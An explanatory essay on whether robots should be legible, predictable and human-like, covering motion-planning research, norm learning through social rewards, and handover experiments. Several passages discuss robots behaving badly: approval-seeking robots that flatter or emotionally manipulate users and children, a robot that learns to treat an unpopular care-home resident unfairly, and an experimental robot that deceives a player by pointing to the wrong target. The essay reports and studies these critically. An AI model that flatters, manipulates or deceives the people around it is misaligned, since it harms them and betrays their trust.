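# Should robots be understandable, predictable and human-like? Ethical arguments and evidence

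## What it takes to understand and predict a robot

Human–robot interaction is the study of how people and robots work, move and communicate around one another. It includes the ethical questions of whether people near a robot have a claim to know what it is doing and will do next, and whether the robot ought to behave like a person so that they can. Sciutti, Mara and colleagues (2018), in *Humanizing Human-Robot Interaction*, illustrate the problem with a pedestrian and a self-driving car. The car's software has to infer from the pedestrian's gestures or the way her body is turned that she wants to cross the road, and then stop the car. She also needs a sign from the car of whether it will stop or, because stopping would be more dangerous, drive on. If the car detects her intention and signals what it will do, she can cross or wait safely.

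A manufacturer could avoid the need for signalling by making the car stop whenever a pedestrian is in view. This would be very safe but, as Sciutti and colleagues point out, inefficient. On a shopping street, somebody is nearly always in view, usually with no wish to cross, so the car would hardly move. The car is also an easy case because it can only stop or go. They argue that advance notice matters more when a robot could do any of several things, or when the people around it have no experience of such machines. An assembly-line arm that repeats one movement all day doesn't need to give advance notice.

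Most robots at work are still of that repetitive kind. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, put the number of industrial robots at around 5 million. Humanoids, robots with a head, arms and usually two legs, are far fewer, but shipments are projected to rise from about 2,500 in 2024 to around 82,000 in 2026. Rachman and colleagues expect much of the coming generation of robots to take less human shapes, so the question of what people can read from a robot also applies to machines without faces.

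### Legible, predictable, explicable

A robot is *understandable* when people can tell what it is doing, what it will do next and, when it matters, why. Researchers have split this into narrower properties whose names sound like synonyms.

- *Legible* behaviour lets an observer work out the robot's goal early.
- *Predictable* behaviour matches what a person who already knows the goal would expect.
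- An *explicable* plan makes sense given what the observer believes about the robot and its task.

A robot's movement can be predictable without being legible, that is, without quickly showing an onlooker what the robot is trying to do. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) uses clearing a table after dinner as its running example. Suppose a cup and a glass stand close together and the robot is reaching for the glass. If its hand goes straight there, the movement is predictable, because anyone who knew the goal would expect that path. But it is not very legible, because for most of its length it looks like a straight reach for the cup. The movement becomes legible if the hand swings out wide, on the side away from the cup. An onlooker can then tell almost at once which object it is heading for, although the hand is no longer taking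 the path people expect.

A robot carries a diner's glass to the kitchen the long way round because its outstretched arm might hit the wall in the short passage. (The arm and the wall come from a diagram in *Explicability?* by Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018.) The diners may know that the robot is going to the kitchen, but they don't know about the arm, so the detour looks pointless. The plan is inexplicable to them even though it is better for the robot.

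Dragan and Srinivasa compare understandability and predictability to handwriting. People try to write clearly when others will read it, which makes the writing understandable. In a diary they scrawl out of habit, which is predictable because a friend who opened the diary would expect it.

The literature uses these words inconsistently. Chakraborti and colleagues call a plan explicable when it comes close to what an observer expects for a known goal, which is nearly what Dragan and Srinivasa mean by predictable. Chakraborti's group uses "predictable" for a plan that leaves few possible continuations. Dragan and Srinivasa's sense is better because it is closer to ordinary speech, but the other usage draws attention to two awkward cases. If two routes to the kitchen are equally short, either makes sense to the diners, but they can't tell beforehand which one the robot will take. A robot may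 also open with a move so odd that only one continuation remains, so observers know what comes next even though they would not have expected the plan.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) relates all three properties to a gap between what a person knows about a robot and what the robot's own model and plans contain. The person's knowledge is her *mental model*, a working idea of how the robot operates and what it can do. Each property concerns a different part of the gap, and closing one part can open another. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) shows this with a floor manager who watches an office robot. The robot moves in a way meant to show that it is going for the coffee. If the manager does not know which goals the robot is choosing between, the usual definition of legibility cannot apply. If she does know, the same behaviour becomes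 legible and, by the usual definition, inexplicable. A designer therefore can't simply try to increase all three properties.

*Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023) reserves *explainability* for why a robot behaved as it did, and *legibility* for what it is doing or is about to do. It also acknowledges that legibility is vague and hard to measure. Some experimenters ask people to predict the robot's next move, some measure how well people do an unrelated task while the robot drives around them, and some use questionnaires to ask how well people felt they understood the robot. These measures are not interchangeable, because a person can feel sure that she understands a robot but wrongly predict where it is going, and only the accuracy of her prediction matters for her safety.

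### How people read a goal from a movement

People tend to see others' actions as aimed at a goal, and even infants show surprise when an action does not fit its goal. The psychologists Csibra and Gergely, on whom Dragan and Srinivasa draw, describe two kinds of inference. One goes from action to goal, as when someone sees a person pour beans into a grinder and infers that she is making coffee. The other goes from goal to action, as when someone knows that a person wants coffee and expects her to reach for the beans. Legible movement supports the first kind of inference, and predictable movement supports the second.

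Both rest on what psychologists call the principle of rational action, which is that observers expect an agent to pursue its goal in an efficient or at least justifiable way. Experiments suggest that they expect the same of robots. An onlooker who sees a robot's hand move unconsciously considers which object this movement would be a sensible way to reach. If the hand bends away from the cup, she rules the cup out, because that would be a poor way to reach it. Dragan and Srinivasa turned this reasoning into a probability calculation. Experiments in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) bore out the calculation's prediction that the two properties can conflict.

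Whether people can predict a robot then depends on what they count as efficient. It is reasonable to assume that they expect a robot's arm to take a short path. Their expectations are much less clear for a job with many steps, and Chakraborti and colleagues doubt that a model of expectations learned from a crowd will fit any particular person. People's judgements also change while the robot is working. For example, a detour can seem senseless until the robot comes back with the tray it went to fetch.

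### Five kinds of human-likeness

*Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* lists mimicking human behaviour as one way to make a robot legible. Whether that is wise depends on the kind of resemblance. In *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, Phillips and de Visser (2026) define human-likeness as a property of design, the extent to which a machine includes elements that its makers intended as imitations of human traits, processes or behaviour. This definition is broad enough that even a way of learning can count. The dispute over understandable robots requires distinguishing five kinds of human-likeness.

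- Appearance: a face, skin, arms and legs.
- Movement: reaching, walking or slowing down as a human body would.
- Social signals: gaze, nods, speech, giving way to someone in a corridor.
- Reasoning: internal processes that work as human thought does.
- Moral judgement: weighing right and wrong as people do.

A robot may be human-like in one of these ways and not in the others. Phillips and de Visser mention robots with a very detailed face and no body. A car has no face but could still give way at a crossing as a courteous driver would. Sciutti and colleagues want robots to communicate in ways that come naturally to people, but they say this does not require a human appearance or simulated emotion, and they mean their proposal to work for cars and flying drones too. Sandini, Sciutti and Morasso (2025), in *Mutual human-robot understanding for a robot-enhanced society*, focus instead on human-like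 reasoning. They argue that deep mutual understanding needs a robot whose cognitive architecture has the same structure as a person's, and they admit that such robots are a long way off.

Onlookers separate the five less neatly. *Anthropomorphism* is people's tendency to credit machines with human thoughts, feelings or intentions, and it can happen with little encouragement from the design. Axelsson and Shevlin (2026), in *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, therefore distinguish what users perceive from anthropomimesis, their term for what developers build in. Research reviewed by Phillips and de Visser found that people credit a robot with feelings, social understanding and a sense of right and wrong based on facial features alone, while they use its arms, legs and hands to judge what it can physically do. A human-like face can thus lead people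 to believe a robot has moral judgement that it lacks. For hospitals, Phillips and de Visser propose holding back the facial cues that invite this mistake.

Even a person who reads a robot's cue correctly may not know why the robot gave it or what it will do next. In another of their examples, a robot with eyes backs off as a person approaches. She may conclude that it is frightened or that it is politely making room, and each conclusion would lead her to expect something different if she took another step forward.

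*Machine ethics* is the study of how to make machines behave in morally acceptable ways. *Bio-inspired cognitive robotics vs. embodied AI for socially acceptable, civilized robots* (2026), a paper from the Italian Institute of Technology, describes two methods for AI models that control robots. Engineers can slant the training data towards ethical conduct or attach a system of values to the trained model. The paper finds no guarantee that either method is reliable once the robot acts entirely on its own. Even if they were reliable, people nearby might still be unable to follow what the robot was doing, and being easy to understand would not stop a robot from doing harm.

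### The ethical reasons

The most obvious reason to make robots predictable is that they are heavy moving machines that can injure people. Rachman and colleagues argue that people must be able to predict a robot's behaviour to use it at all. They calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day, which could be deadly in a hospital.

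People should also be able to choose and to object. *Bio-inspired cognitive robotics vs. embodied AI for socially acceptable, civilized robots* endorses the principle that people must be able to take back any decision they hand over to a machine, to protect human choice and responsibility. People can hardly use that power if they learn of the robot's plan only after it has acted, and EU law includes a duty to communicate planned actions.

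Unpredictable robots may also cause stress. Sciutti and colleagues cite long-standing findings that ambiguous and unpredictable events make people uncomfortable or anxious, and that people under physical threat prefer a warning signal. Some of this evidence, such as research on the fear of spiders, is rather remote from robots, but they also report studies of shared pick-and-place work in which people felt more comfortable the better they could predict the robot's next action.

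Finally, someone has to be responsible for harm. Axelsson and Shevlin argue that the designer is responsible for a user's mistaken belief that a robot has human qualities if an aggressively human-like design produced that belief, but that the user may bear more of the responsibility if the belief was idiosyncratic. They make an exception for users such as children and people with cognitive impairments, because the designer should have foreseen their vulnerability.

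People need different information about a robot for each of these reasons, so a design that helps with one may not help with the others. To keep out of the way of a moving arm, a person needs to know where it will be in the next second, and the purpose of the movement hardly matters. To object to a robot's plan, she needs to learn its goal while there is still time to stop it. An accident investigator needs to know the robot's reasons but can wait for them.

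### Where the positions part

Four positions have formed around these demands.

- Roboticists at the Italian Institute of Technology trace ethical behaviour to *embodied cognition*, thinking that takes shape through a body's own dealings with the world, and want robots that have it and whose development and social interaction with people then educate it, much as they do in a child.
- Advocates of human-like behaviour want robots to use movements and signals that people can already read, and to keep to *social norms*, the shared and often unwritten expectations about how to behave in a given setting.
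- Critics of human-like design want robots to be plainly machines, because a human-like robot may deceive people or raise false expectations of what it can do.
- Those who put the best action first want the robot to carry out its *optimal plan*, the one with the lowest cost by its own measure of time, distance or energy, even where onlookers find it strange.

This is partly a disagreement about values, such as whether a comforting illusion wrongs the person it comforts, but much of it depends on facts. How much extra time or energy does a robot use to make its behaviour readable, and does the person working alongside it save as much in return? Do people expect a robot to follow its best plan, or do they sometimes expect a worse one? When a robot looks or acts like a person, do the people around it get better at predicting it, or only more confident? And what happens when automated cars share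 the road with pedestrians and human drivers?

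## The view that ethical behaviour starts with social interaction

People have long disagreed about ethics, so an engineer who wants to build an ethical robot has no agreed standard to follow. The roboticists Rolf, Crook and Steil (2018) start from this difficulty in *From Social Interaction to Ethical AI*. They complain that much of the debate about ethical machines is about dilemmas that people can't resolve among themselves. The usual example is a car that has to hit either a child or a grandmother. They would rather ask what behaviour the people around a machine find socially acceptable.

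They argue that whether a machine may live among people depends on whether people accept it, whatever their moral theories, because they will switch off or send back a robot whose behaviour they can't stand. What people accept varies with culture and setting. Nobody could write all of it down in advance, so a robot that adapts to its surroundings has to learn it from the people there. They say it can do so if interaction is itself rewarding for the robot and rejection is a loss. "Rewarding" here has the technical meaning used in *reinforcement learning*, where a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more.

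This view depends mostly on its last step. A robot that gained nothing from company, and lost nothing when people turned away, would have no reason to adjust to them. By contrast, Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), an essay by the psychologist Bertram Malle, attributes children's willingness to follow rules partly to their intense attachment to other people's approval and their sensitivity to exclusion.

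For Malle, norms also tell people what to do, what to expect and whose job something is, which helps to explain why human behaviour, though varied, seems fairly predictable to other humans. He mainly wants robots to know the norms so that they can predict people, but norms should also help people predict robots. If a robot follows the customs of a ward, the nurses can anticipate what it will do without studying how it works. But if the robot keeps learning, its behaviour may change, and the nurses' expectations will then be out of date.

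### How a robot would learn what people accept

Rolf, Crook and Steil's design gives the robot *social needs*, a metaphor for quantities, such as company or approval, that its software tries to keep at a satisfactory level. The robot reads feedback signals from people, such as a smile or a frown, which raise or lower those quantities. It also understands language, because some acts, such as dropping a baby, are too harmful to learn about by trying them. Finally, it remembers its relationships so that it can treat each person according to their shared history, since a joke that an old housemate enjoys may offend a visitor.

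Malle's essay on Robohub describes how children learn norms. They pick up regularities in what people do, notice when someone breaks one, and judge from the strength of the response whether it was a strict rule or a convenience. A robot would need years of home life to do the same. Failing that, Malle suggests it could learn from a library of film and television, with people helping it to categorise what it sees. Observation can't teach a prohibition that everybody obeys, because there is nothing to see. For such cases Malle relies on teaching by demonstration and speech, and the robot then has to grasp that a rule somebody states in the kitchen may not hold in the garden.

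Some who share the general view give language a smaller role. Pitti (2018), in *Ideas from Developmental Robotics and Embodied AI*, argues that engineers should code no ethical rules and that a robot should acquire its ethics through physical interaction with people, by imitation and by trial and error. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that programmers simulate a child's mind and then educate it. Pitti accepts that such a robot will sometimes fail while it tests its guesses. Failure is tolerable when the robot misjudges a joke, but not in the case of the baby, where Rolf, Crook and Steil's reliance on language is the better design.

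A robot that learns by watching people learns the norms they apply to one another, which may not be the norms they apply to robots. Arnold and Scheutz note in *Beyond Moral Dilemmas* that people sometimes judge a robot's action by different moral standards from a human's, so a robot that copied human behaviour perfectly could still offend people.

### Why the rewards should not be added up

A robot with several needs has to balance them, usually by giving each a number and adding the numbers. Rolf, Crook and Steil object to this method, and an invented example shows why. Suppose a companion robot hurts someone, which scores minus 10, and has eleven pleasant exchanges the same afternoon, which score plus 1 each. The total is plus 1. A robot that interacted with no one would score 0, so software that maximises the sum would rank the afternoon with the injury higher.

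Even with a penalty of 100 for doing harm, 101 pleasant exchanges would outweigh it. An infinite penalty would prevent this, but it would also stop the robot from taking any action with the slightest chance of doing harm, including handing someone a cup of tea.

Others have reached similar conclusions about single-number rewards in general. Skalse and Abate, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, derive the conditions under which such a reward can express a task with several objectives, and find that in most cases it can't. Vamplew and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough*, argue that even when a single number produces intelligent behaviour, it brings unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical conduct. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes the milder position that a weighted sum is simple to implement but may miss the behaviour that the people concerned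 intended, so designers often combine the objectives non-linearly.

Rolf published one such combination in 2020, and Al-Husaini and Rolf (2022), in *Getting Priorities Right*, build on it. For two needs with expected totals $V_1$ and $V_2$, the robot maximises

$$V = -\left(e^{-V_1} + e^{-V_2}\right).$$

With harm as the first need and company as the second, the invented figures for the afternoon with the injury are $V_1 = -10$ and $V_2 = 11$, which this formula turns into a score of about −22,026. Staying in the corner scores −2, which is much higher. More pleasant exchanges can't make up for the injury, because they only shrink the second term towards zero and leave the first unchanged.

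The formula still allows some trades. If the robot has been so helpful that its total for the first need is plus 5, while its total for company is 0, an act that does 1 point of harm and brings 1 point of company improves the score from about −1.01 to −0.39. Al-Husaini and Rolf let the designer give a need priority by subtracting a constant from its total, and a constant of 5 would block this particular trade. But if the total rose to plus 10, the robot would make the trade again. That may be sensible for batteries, but it is an odd way to treat injuries, because a robot that had helped people enough would be allowed to do them small harms.

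The 2018 paper is a roadmap and reports no experiments, but Al-Husaini and Rolf tested one piece of it in simulations. Their agent moved around a grid, losing energy with each move. Some squares restored its energy or physical health, and others did damage. It also earned extra reward for visiting squares it had rarely seen, a simple form of curiosity. In the hardest of four set-ups, a 7-by-20 grid with energy and health as separate needs, the agent that summed its rewards had a negative energy total in 96.75% of time steps. The agent that used the non-linear formula had a negative total in 9.89% and explored about as well. Weighting energy and health more heavily in the sum might have narrowed the gap.

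These results support the objection to sums, but they concern an agent that neglected its own survival out of curiosity. The simulation contained no people and no social needs, so it can't show whether a robot would learn manners from approval and rejection.

### What moral competence takes

A robot could behave acceptably most of the time and still be unable to say why. In *Learning How to Behave*, Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz require more than acceptable behaviour. They divide moral competence into two constituents, moral norms and a moral vocabulary, and three activities: moral judgment, moral action and moral communication.

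One of Malle's cases shows what each component would contribute. A cancer patient begs a robot nurse for more morphine, and the supervising doctor isn't available to approve it. The relevant norms include the rule that a doctor must approve the dose and the duty to relieve pain. Without a moral vocabulary, the robot couldn't represent the difference between forbidden and merely unusual actions. Judgment means working out whether giving or withholding the drug would be wrong, and action means doing one or the other. Afterwards, the robot has to answer to the patient, the doctor or both.

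Nothing in the reward design covers this last activity. Malle points out in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* that people respond to moral criticism with justifications, excuses and apologies. A robot that withholds morphine only because people approved of earlier refusals has no justification to offer, even if it was right to refuse. It also can't help the patient understand why it refused, so its behaviour isn't understandable in the fullest sense.

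*Robot Morality* criticises Malle's framework, calling his argument from the function of norms too simple and finding inconsistencies in every component. It also objects that the components are so close to the ordinary idea of a person that a robot with all of them would raise the question of whether it was a person. The last objection seems the most serious for a manufacturer, who wants to build a dependable robot nurse without first having to settle what counts as a person. But a robot can have a working list of norms and report which one it followed without having all of Malle's components.

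### Interaction as a tacit bargain

Another weakness of learning from approval is that the robot learns what people liked in the past, while much of social life consists of new situations. Chater (2023), in *How could we make a social robot?*, explains that people cope with these by *virtual bargaining*. Each person imagines what they would all agree to if they negotiated, then does their part. Misyak and Chater (2014) proposed the theory in *Virtual bargaining* as an alternative to standard game theory, which often leaves several solutions open.

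An experiment by Misyak and colleagues, which Chater describes, illustrates this process. Two players, a sender and a receiver, face three boxes. Each box hides either a banana, which earns both players points, or a scorpion, which loses them both many points. The sender knows what each box contains and may put one marker on one box. The receiver then decides which boxes to open.

If both players know that there is one banana and two scorpions, the sender marks the banana. If both know that there are two bananas and one scorpion, senders typically switch at once and mark the scorpion, and receivers open the other two boxes. The marker now means the opposite. The players had no chance to develop this as a habit, because the experimenters paired them randomly and anonymously with a new partner on every trial.

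The players' choices also depend on their shared knowledge. Senders mark the scorpion much less often when they know that the receiver hasn't learned how many bananas there are. When both know that the receiver may open only one box, senders usually go back to marking a banana.

A robot that had learned from a hundred one-banana rounds that the marked box is the good one would open the marked box even when it held the scorpion. Feedback would eventually correct it, but people get this right on the first attempt. Chater thinks norms grow out of such improvised agreements, much as case law does, with each agreement drawing on earlier ones and becoming a precedent for later ones. On this account, a robot that only absorbed existing norms would miss the process by which people make and revise them.

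Chater also distinguishes interacting with a person from acting upon her. Suppose a colleague arrives at a crowded conference and needs to register. Someone who waves and points towards the desk is interacting with her, because both understand what the signal is for. Picking her up and putting her down at the desk would help her just as much, but it would only be acting upon her. A robot could be very good at this second kind of help, but the people it helped might still find it baffling because they would have had no part in the plan.

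Chater doubts that robots will bargain in this way soon. A virtual bargain works only if both sides simulate the same one, so each has to leave out whatever the other doesn't know. People can assume much shared knowledge because they have similar minds and upbringings, but a robot's makers would have to build that knowledge in or train the robot to have it. Chater concludes that this may require modelling all of human thought.

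Part of his case is dated because he illustrates the limits of language models mostly with GPT-3, a 2020 system that much stronger models have replaced. GPT-3 once answered that a blade of grass has one eye. His point about shared knowledge doesn't depend on those examples, because a system can talk fluently and still misjudge what the person it is talking to knows.

### When the accepted norm is unjust

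Suppose that most residents of a care home dislike one woman because of where she comes from, and grumble whenever the robot serves her before them. A robot that learns to minimise grumbling will learn to serve her last, and will have learned the local norm correctly. Her displeasure counts too, but it is outweighed by that of the twenty residents who grumble.

The basic objection to this approach is that what people accept can differ from what is right. This is especially likely to happen at the expense of people whose approval counts for little, and care robots will work among many such people. Malle says that a robot should learn the norms of its community, just as a newborn does. But a child may grow up to reject those norms, while a robot that depends on approval always has a reason not to. Pitti expects robots to pick up our biases and taboos and hopes that they will act as a mirror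 in which we notice our faults, but that would do little for the woman waiting for her lunch.

Rolf, Crook and Steil could reply from their starting point, which is that people disagree about ethics. If they do, an engineer who overrides the residents only replaces one group's norms with another's. This reply is good for hard questions but much weaker in the care home, because people who will never agree about the car and the grandmother can agree that nobody should go hungry for being unpopular.

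A better reply is that communities also have norms about their norms. Malle stresses that people know when one norm overrides another, and a care home will usually have a rule of equal treatment that its manager could teach the robot in words. But the robot then has to weigh an instruction it heard once against displeasure it encounters at every meal. The designer decides how much weight the instruction gets, and so still makes a moral decision. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* describes a way to make that decision explicit, in which the system learns several policies and the people with a stake in it choose among them when it is in use. Someone must still decide whether the woman is one of the people who choose.

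The view explains how robots could learn manners more convincingly than it explains what makes conduct right. Rolf, Crook and Steil could accept much of this, since they aim to find what is acceptable and leave ideal ethics aside. Still, this limit means that a robot's popularity with those around it doesn't prove that it treats them well.

### When approval comes cheaply

The patient who begs for morphine would be grateful to a robot that gave it to her. If gratitude rewards the robot, it has a motive to give in, and similar motives would tempt it to praise bad cooking or agree with whoever is speaking. Malle expects properly built robots to have a moral advantage over people because they will have no self-interest. A robot with social needs gives up some of that advantage, because the needs that make it attentive to people also give it something to gain from them.

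Flattery starts to become manipulation when the robot tries to influence the feelings that produce its reward. Arnold and Scheutz imagine a family robot that gives high fives and plays the manufacturer's jingle whenever someone touches it and looks happy. A child pushes it in frustration, and a parent angrily pulls the child away. The robot then shows a game on its chest screen and invites the child to sit in its warm lap. Arnold and Scheutz ask when designing for engagement becomes manipulation of people's vulnerabilities, and whose interests the robot serves. They offer the scene as a prompt for research and have no data on how often this would happen. NORRAG, an education-policy network, describes guardrails for children's AI that ban emotional prompts such as "I'm sad when you leave". A robot that lost reward when people left would have an incentive to learn such prompts.

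Remembering its relationships might help a robot behave ethically. A person who discovers that her robot companion has been flattering her will probably stop enjoying its praise, so a robot that looks far enough ahead would do better to be honest. But this reasoning holds only if she would discover the flattery, and a lonely person may not want to know.

A designer could also make the person's long-term good a separate need that takes priority over approval. Arnold and Scheutz mention a therapeutic vehicle that could steer a child around every obstacle but is set up to help the therapist teach the child to steer. A robot that sought only the child's immediate approval would presumably take over the steering. The vehicle avoids this because it follows a therapist's decision about what the child needs, rather than the child's smiles.

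### Understanding people can serve any purpose

Robots that understand people well are also better equipped to harm them. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) demonstrated this with a guessing game between two Nao robots, humanoids 60 centimetres tall. One robot stood in for a human player, and the other acted as the assistant. Two positions on the floor served as buttons, one correct and one incorrect, and only the assistant knew which was which.

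About once a second, the assistant inferred from the player's direction which button it was heading for. It then simulated five options: doing nothing, going to the left or the right button itself, and pointing at the left or the right button. It scored each outcome by how far a robot ended up from the incorrect button. With $d$ as that distance in metres, the score was

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(d - 0.25)}}.$$

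A robot that ended on the wrong button scored about 0.08, and one that stopped half a metre away scored about 0.92. Vanderelst and Winfield then made three versions of the assistant by changing one line of code, which determined whose score counted.

- The helpful assistant maximised the player's score. It waved and pointed to the correct button when the player was going wrong, and otherwise left it alone.
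- The competitive assistant maximised its own score and went to the correct button itself, whatever the player did.
- The aggressive assistant minimised the player's score. It pointed to the incorrect button when the player was going right, and did nothing when the player was already going wrong.

The player was a robot that obeyed any pointing gesture, so the experiment doesn't show how easily people would fall for the trick. It does show that the same ability to predict a player worked equally well for helping, competing and harming. The gesture was also just as clear in the aggressive version as in the helpful one, so a person who read it correctly still wouldn't know whether to follow it.

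Supporters of the social view can point out that this assistant learned nothing from anybody. Its ethics sat in a separate module, an arrangement Pitti warns against, whereas a robot whose conduct had developed over years among people would have no single line of code to change. This only partly answers the objection, because although learned habits would be harder to edit, somebody still has to write the reward that trains them. A designer who reversed the reward's sign at the start would presumably get a robot that learned to do what people hate.

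Virtual bargaining doesn't remove the problem either. In a seminar description, Chater, Misyak and colleagues contrast genuinely social interaction with viewing other people as instruments, and all three assistants, even the helpful one, seem to view people as instruments. But Chater also imagines two archenemies playing the game with the bananas and scorpions. Each can work out what the marker would mean between partners, and each expects the other to use it to deceive. So an agent can understand a bargain without intending to keep it.

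Vanderelst and Winfield still favour building ethical robots. They considered a technical safeguard that would require a robot to confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed, but they thought it unlikely to deter a determined designer or hacker. They argue that robots are tools and that humans must always be responsible for how robots behave, so they look to legislation to prevent misuse.

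## The view that robots should act in human-like ways

A polite robot can still startle people if they can't tell what it is about to do. Sciutti and colleagues think people can predict a robot's actions most easily when it gives the signals they already read in one another. People can infer from someone's movements how confident she is, how heavy or fragile the object in her hands is, and what she means to do with it, even if she doesn't intend to communicate any of this. Sciutti and colleagues want robots to read and give such signals.

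As part of their case, Sciutti and colleagues want robots to do some of the adapting when they work with people. Many people assume that the human must do all of it by learning a complicated set of instructions. Sharing the effort seems fairest to people who never chose to deal with a robot, such as a patient who meets one in a hospital corridor. It might also ease common worries about how fast a robot will move or whether it has understood what someone said.

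### Reading others through one's own actions

The argument rests on the theory that people predict each other's actions by mentally simulating them. Someone who watches a hand reach for a cup simulates the same action in her own motor system, the parts of the brain that plan and control movement, without moving. Because she has reached for many cups, the simulation lets her predict where the hand will go and when it will arrive. If a robot's arm moves as hers would, she should be able to predict its movements the same way, without training. Sandini and colleagues cite evidence that imagining an action uses much the same brain mechanisms as performing it and takes about as long, although some researchers think the simulation happens in separate brain areas.

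Research on infants gives the theory some support. In *Fifteen-month-old infants use velocity information to predict others' action targets*, adults and infants watched a hand move towards buttons, and its speed was the main cue to which button it would press. Adults and 15-month-olds tended to look at the right button before the hand reached it. Infants of 9 and 12 months did not, and they were also worse at pressing buttons themselves. Both skills might simply improve with age, so this doesn't prove that one depends on the other.

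When people watch a movement, their own movements can also shift towards its speed. According to *Motor Contagion during Human-Human and Human-Robot Interaction*, this did not happen when a humanoid robot moved in a non-human way, holding its top speed for at least a second. But the robot's average speed also differed between the human-like and non-human movements, which may have affected the result.

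The CONTACT research unit at the Italian Institute of Technology, where Sandini and Sciutti work, wants robots to be human-like in more than their movement. It accepts that the ultimate robot may not look human but wants it to have "at least an anthropomorphic mind", so that people can understand and predict it. It calls a robot *humane* if the robot keeps a model of people's needs, intentions and limitations, and is transparent, legible and predictable. Under this definition, a robot's appearance doesn't determine whether it is humane, so one with wheels and no face could qualify.

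### The regularities a robot would copy

When a person reaches for something, her hand speeds up smoothly, moves fastest about halfway and slows down smoothly, so a graph of its speed looks like a bell. The *minimum-jerk* model describes this well. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and the model picks the movement that keeps it lowest overall. For a reach of length $D$ that takes time $T$, the hand has travelled this far by time $t$:

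$$x(t) = D\left(10\tau^3 - 15\tau^4 + 6\tau^5\right), \qquad \tau = t/T.$$

After a quarter of the time, the hand has covered about a tenth of the distance. At the midpoint, it moves at 1.875 times its average speed. Many industrial robots instead use a *trapezoidal* profile, in which they speed up at a constant rate, hold a steady speed and then slow down at a constant rate.

The hand also slows down in curves, and the *two-thirds power law* describes this pattern. Its name comes from the exponent in the version for angular speed. For speed along the path, the law is $v = K r^{1/3}$, where $r$ is the radius of the curve and $K$ is a constant. If the radius shrinks to an eighth, the hand slows to half its speed.

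Precision slows people down too. *Fitts' law* gives the time needed to reach a target of width $W$ at distance $D$ as

$$T = a + b\log_2\left(\frac{2D}{W}\right),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that researchers fit to the data. Doubling the distance adds as much time as halving the width. An onlooker who sees a hand approach unusually slowly can guess that it is aiming at something small.

Finally, people usually look at an object before their hand reaches it, so an onlooker can tell their goal from their eyes sooner than from their arm. A robot with a movable head could also look at a cup before reaching for it. But the gaze studies that Sciutti and colleagues cite mostly concern robots reading people, by following someone's head or eyes to work out which object she means or will need next. People may not read a robot's gaze as well as a person's, especially if its cameras aren't where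 its eyes seem to be.

### An experiment with wooden cubes

*Spatiotemporal Movement Planning and Rapid Adaptation for Manual Interaction* (Huber, Kupferberg and colleagues, 2013) tested whether people can tell sooner where a handover will happen when the movement is smooth. Each participant sat at a table and took six wooden cubes, one at a time, from a person or a robot, and could start reaching at any time. The researchers measured the delay between the start of the delivering movement and the start of the participant's reach. When people took cubes from another person, they rarely had to correct their reach midway, which suggests they waited until they knew where the handover would be. A short delay therefore means they worked this out early.

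One robot was a humanoid and the other was a single industrial arm without a head or torso. Each made smooth, minimum-jerk movements and trapezoidal ones. Every movement lasted 1.2 seconds, and both types had the same start and end points.

| Who delivered the cube | Movement | Mean delay before the participant reached |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Natural | 0.23 s |
| Humanoid robot | Smooth | 0.47 s |
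| Humanoid robot | Trapezoidal | 0.61 s |
| Industrial arm | Smooth | 0.71 s |
| Industrial arm | Trapezoidal | 0.85 s |

Participants reacted 0.14 seconds sooner when the robots moved smoothly, a gain of more than a tenth of the movement's duration. The gain was the same for the industrial arm and the humanoid, which supports the claim that human-like movement helps even in a body that isn't human. But participants reacted 0.24 seconds sooner to the humanoid than to the arm, whichever movement profile the robots used. The choice of robot therefore mattered more than the choice of movement, which is a difficulty for a group that cares less about bodies than about minds. The robots differed in their joints as well as their looks, and either difference could explain the gap. The samples were also small, with data from 10 people for the humanoid and 16 or 17 for the arm.

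The comparison between the two movements also has a flaw. The researchers planned the smooth movement as a path of the hand through space, and the trapezoidal one as a set of changing joint angles. A minimum-jerk path between two points is straight, whereas a movement planned joint by joint usually bends. Participants may have reacted sooner because the robot's hand headed straight for the handover point, not because its speed rose and fell like a person's.

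*Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way during Human-Human vs. Human-Machine Interactions* reviews an experiment in which Sciutti and others avoided this problem by asking participants about an object's weight rather than the path. Participants watched films of a person or the humanoid robot iCub handling an object that always looked the same but weighed between 100 and 400 grams. The researchers had programmed the robot's movements to vary with the weight, as a person's do. Participants judged the weight as accurately from the robot as from the person. They could therefore infer something they could not see from the robot's movement, although an object's weight is not the robot's goal.

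### Likeness or efficiency

If onlookers rely on the principle of rational action, they might find an efficient robot easy to interpret even if it didn't move like a human. *Cues to intention bias action perception toward the most efficient trajectory* shows that the expectation of efficiency can affect even where people report seeing a hand. Participants watched a hand suddenly disappear in the middle of a reach, then reported where they had last seen it. If the hand was heading straight for an obstacle, they placed it higher than when the path was clear, as though it had already begun to avoid a collision. If the hand was arching over nothing, they placed it lower than when there was an obstacle to clear.

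The researchers also replaced the hand with a ball, which moved either with the hand's speed profile or in a non-biological way. They concluded that signs of intention produce the bias towards efficient paths. Human-like movement may then have a more modest role than the CONTACT group supposes, which is to prompt onlookers to treat the robot as having a goal. They would then expect it to move efficiently, so the robot would need some human-like movement but wouldn't have to copy every regularity of the human arm.

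### From readable movement to trust

People who find a robot easy to understand may trust it more than they should. In *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) therefore aim for *justified trust*, which is confidence in a robot that can do what people expect and that gives them enough information to understand its behaviour. They say this requires both *human awareness*, the robot's ability to interpret people's actions, and *transparency*, its ability to make its own intentions and decisions clear.

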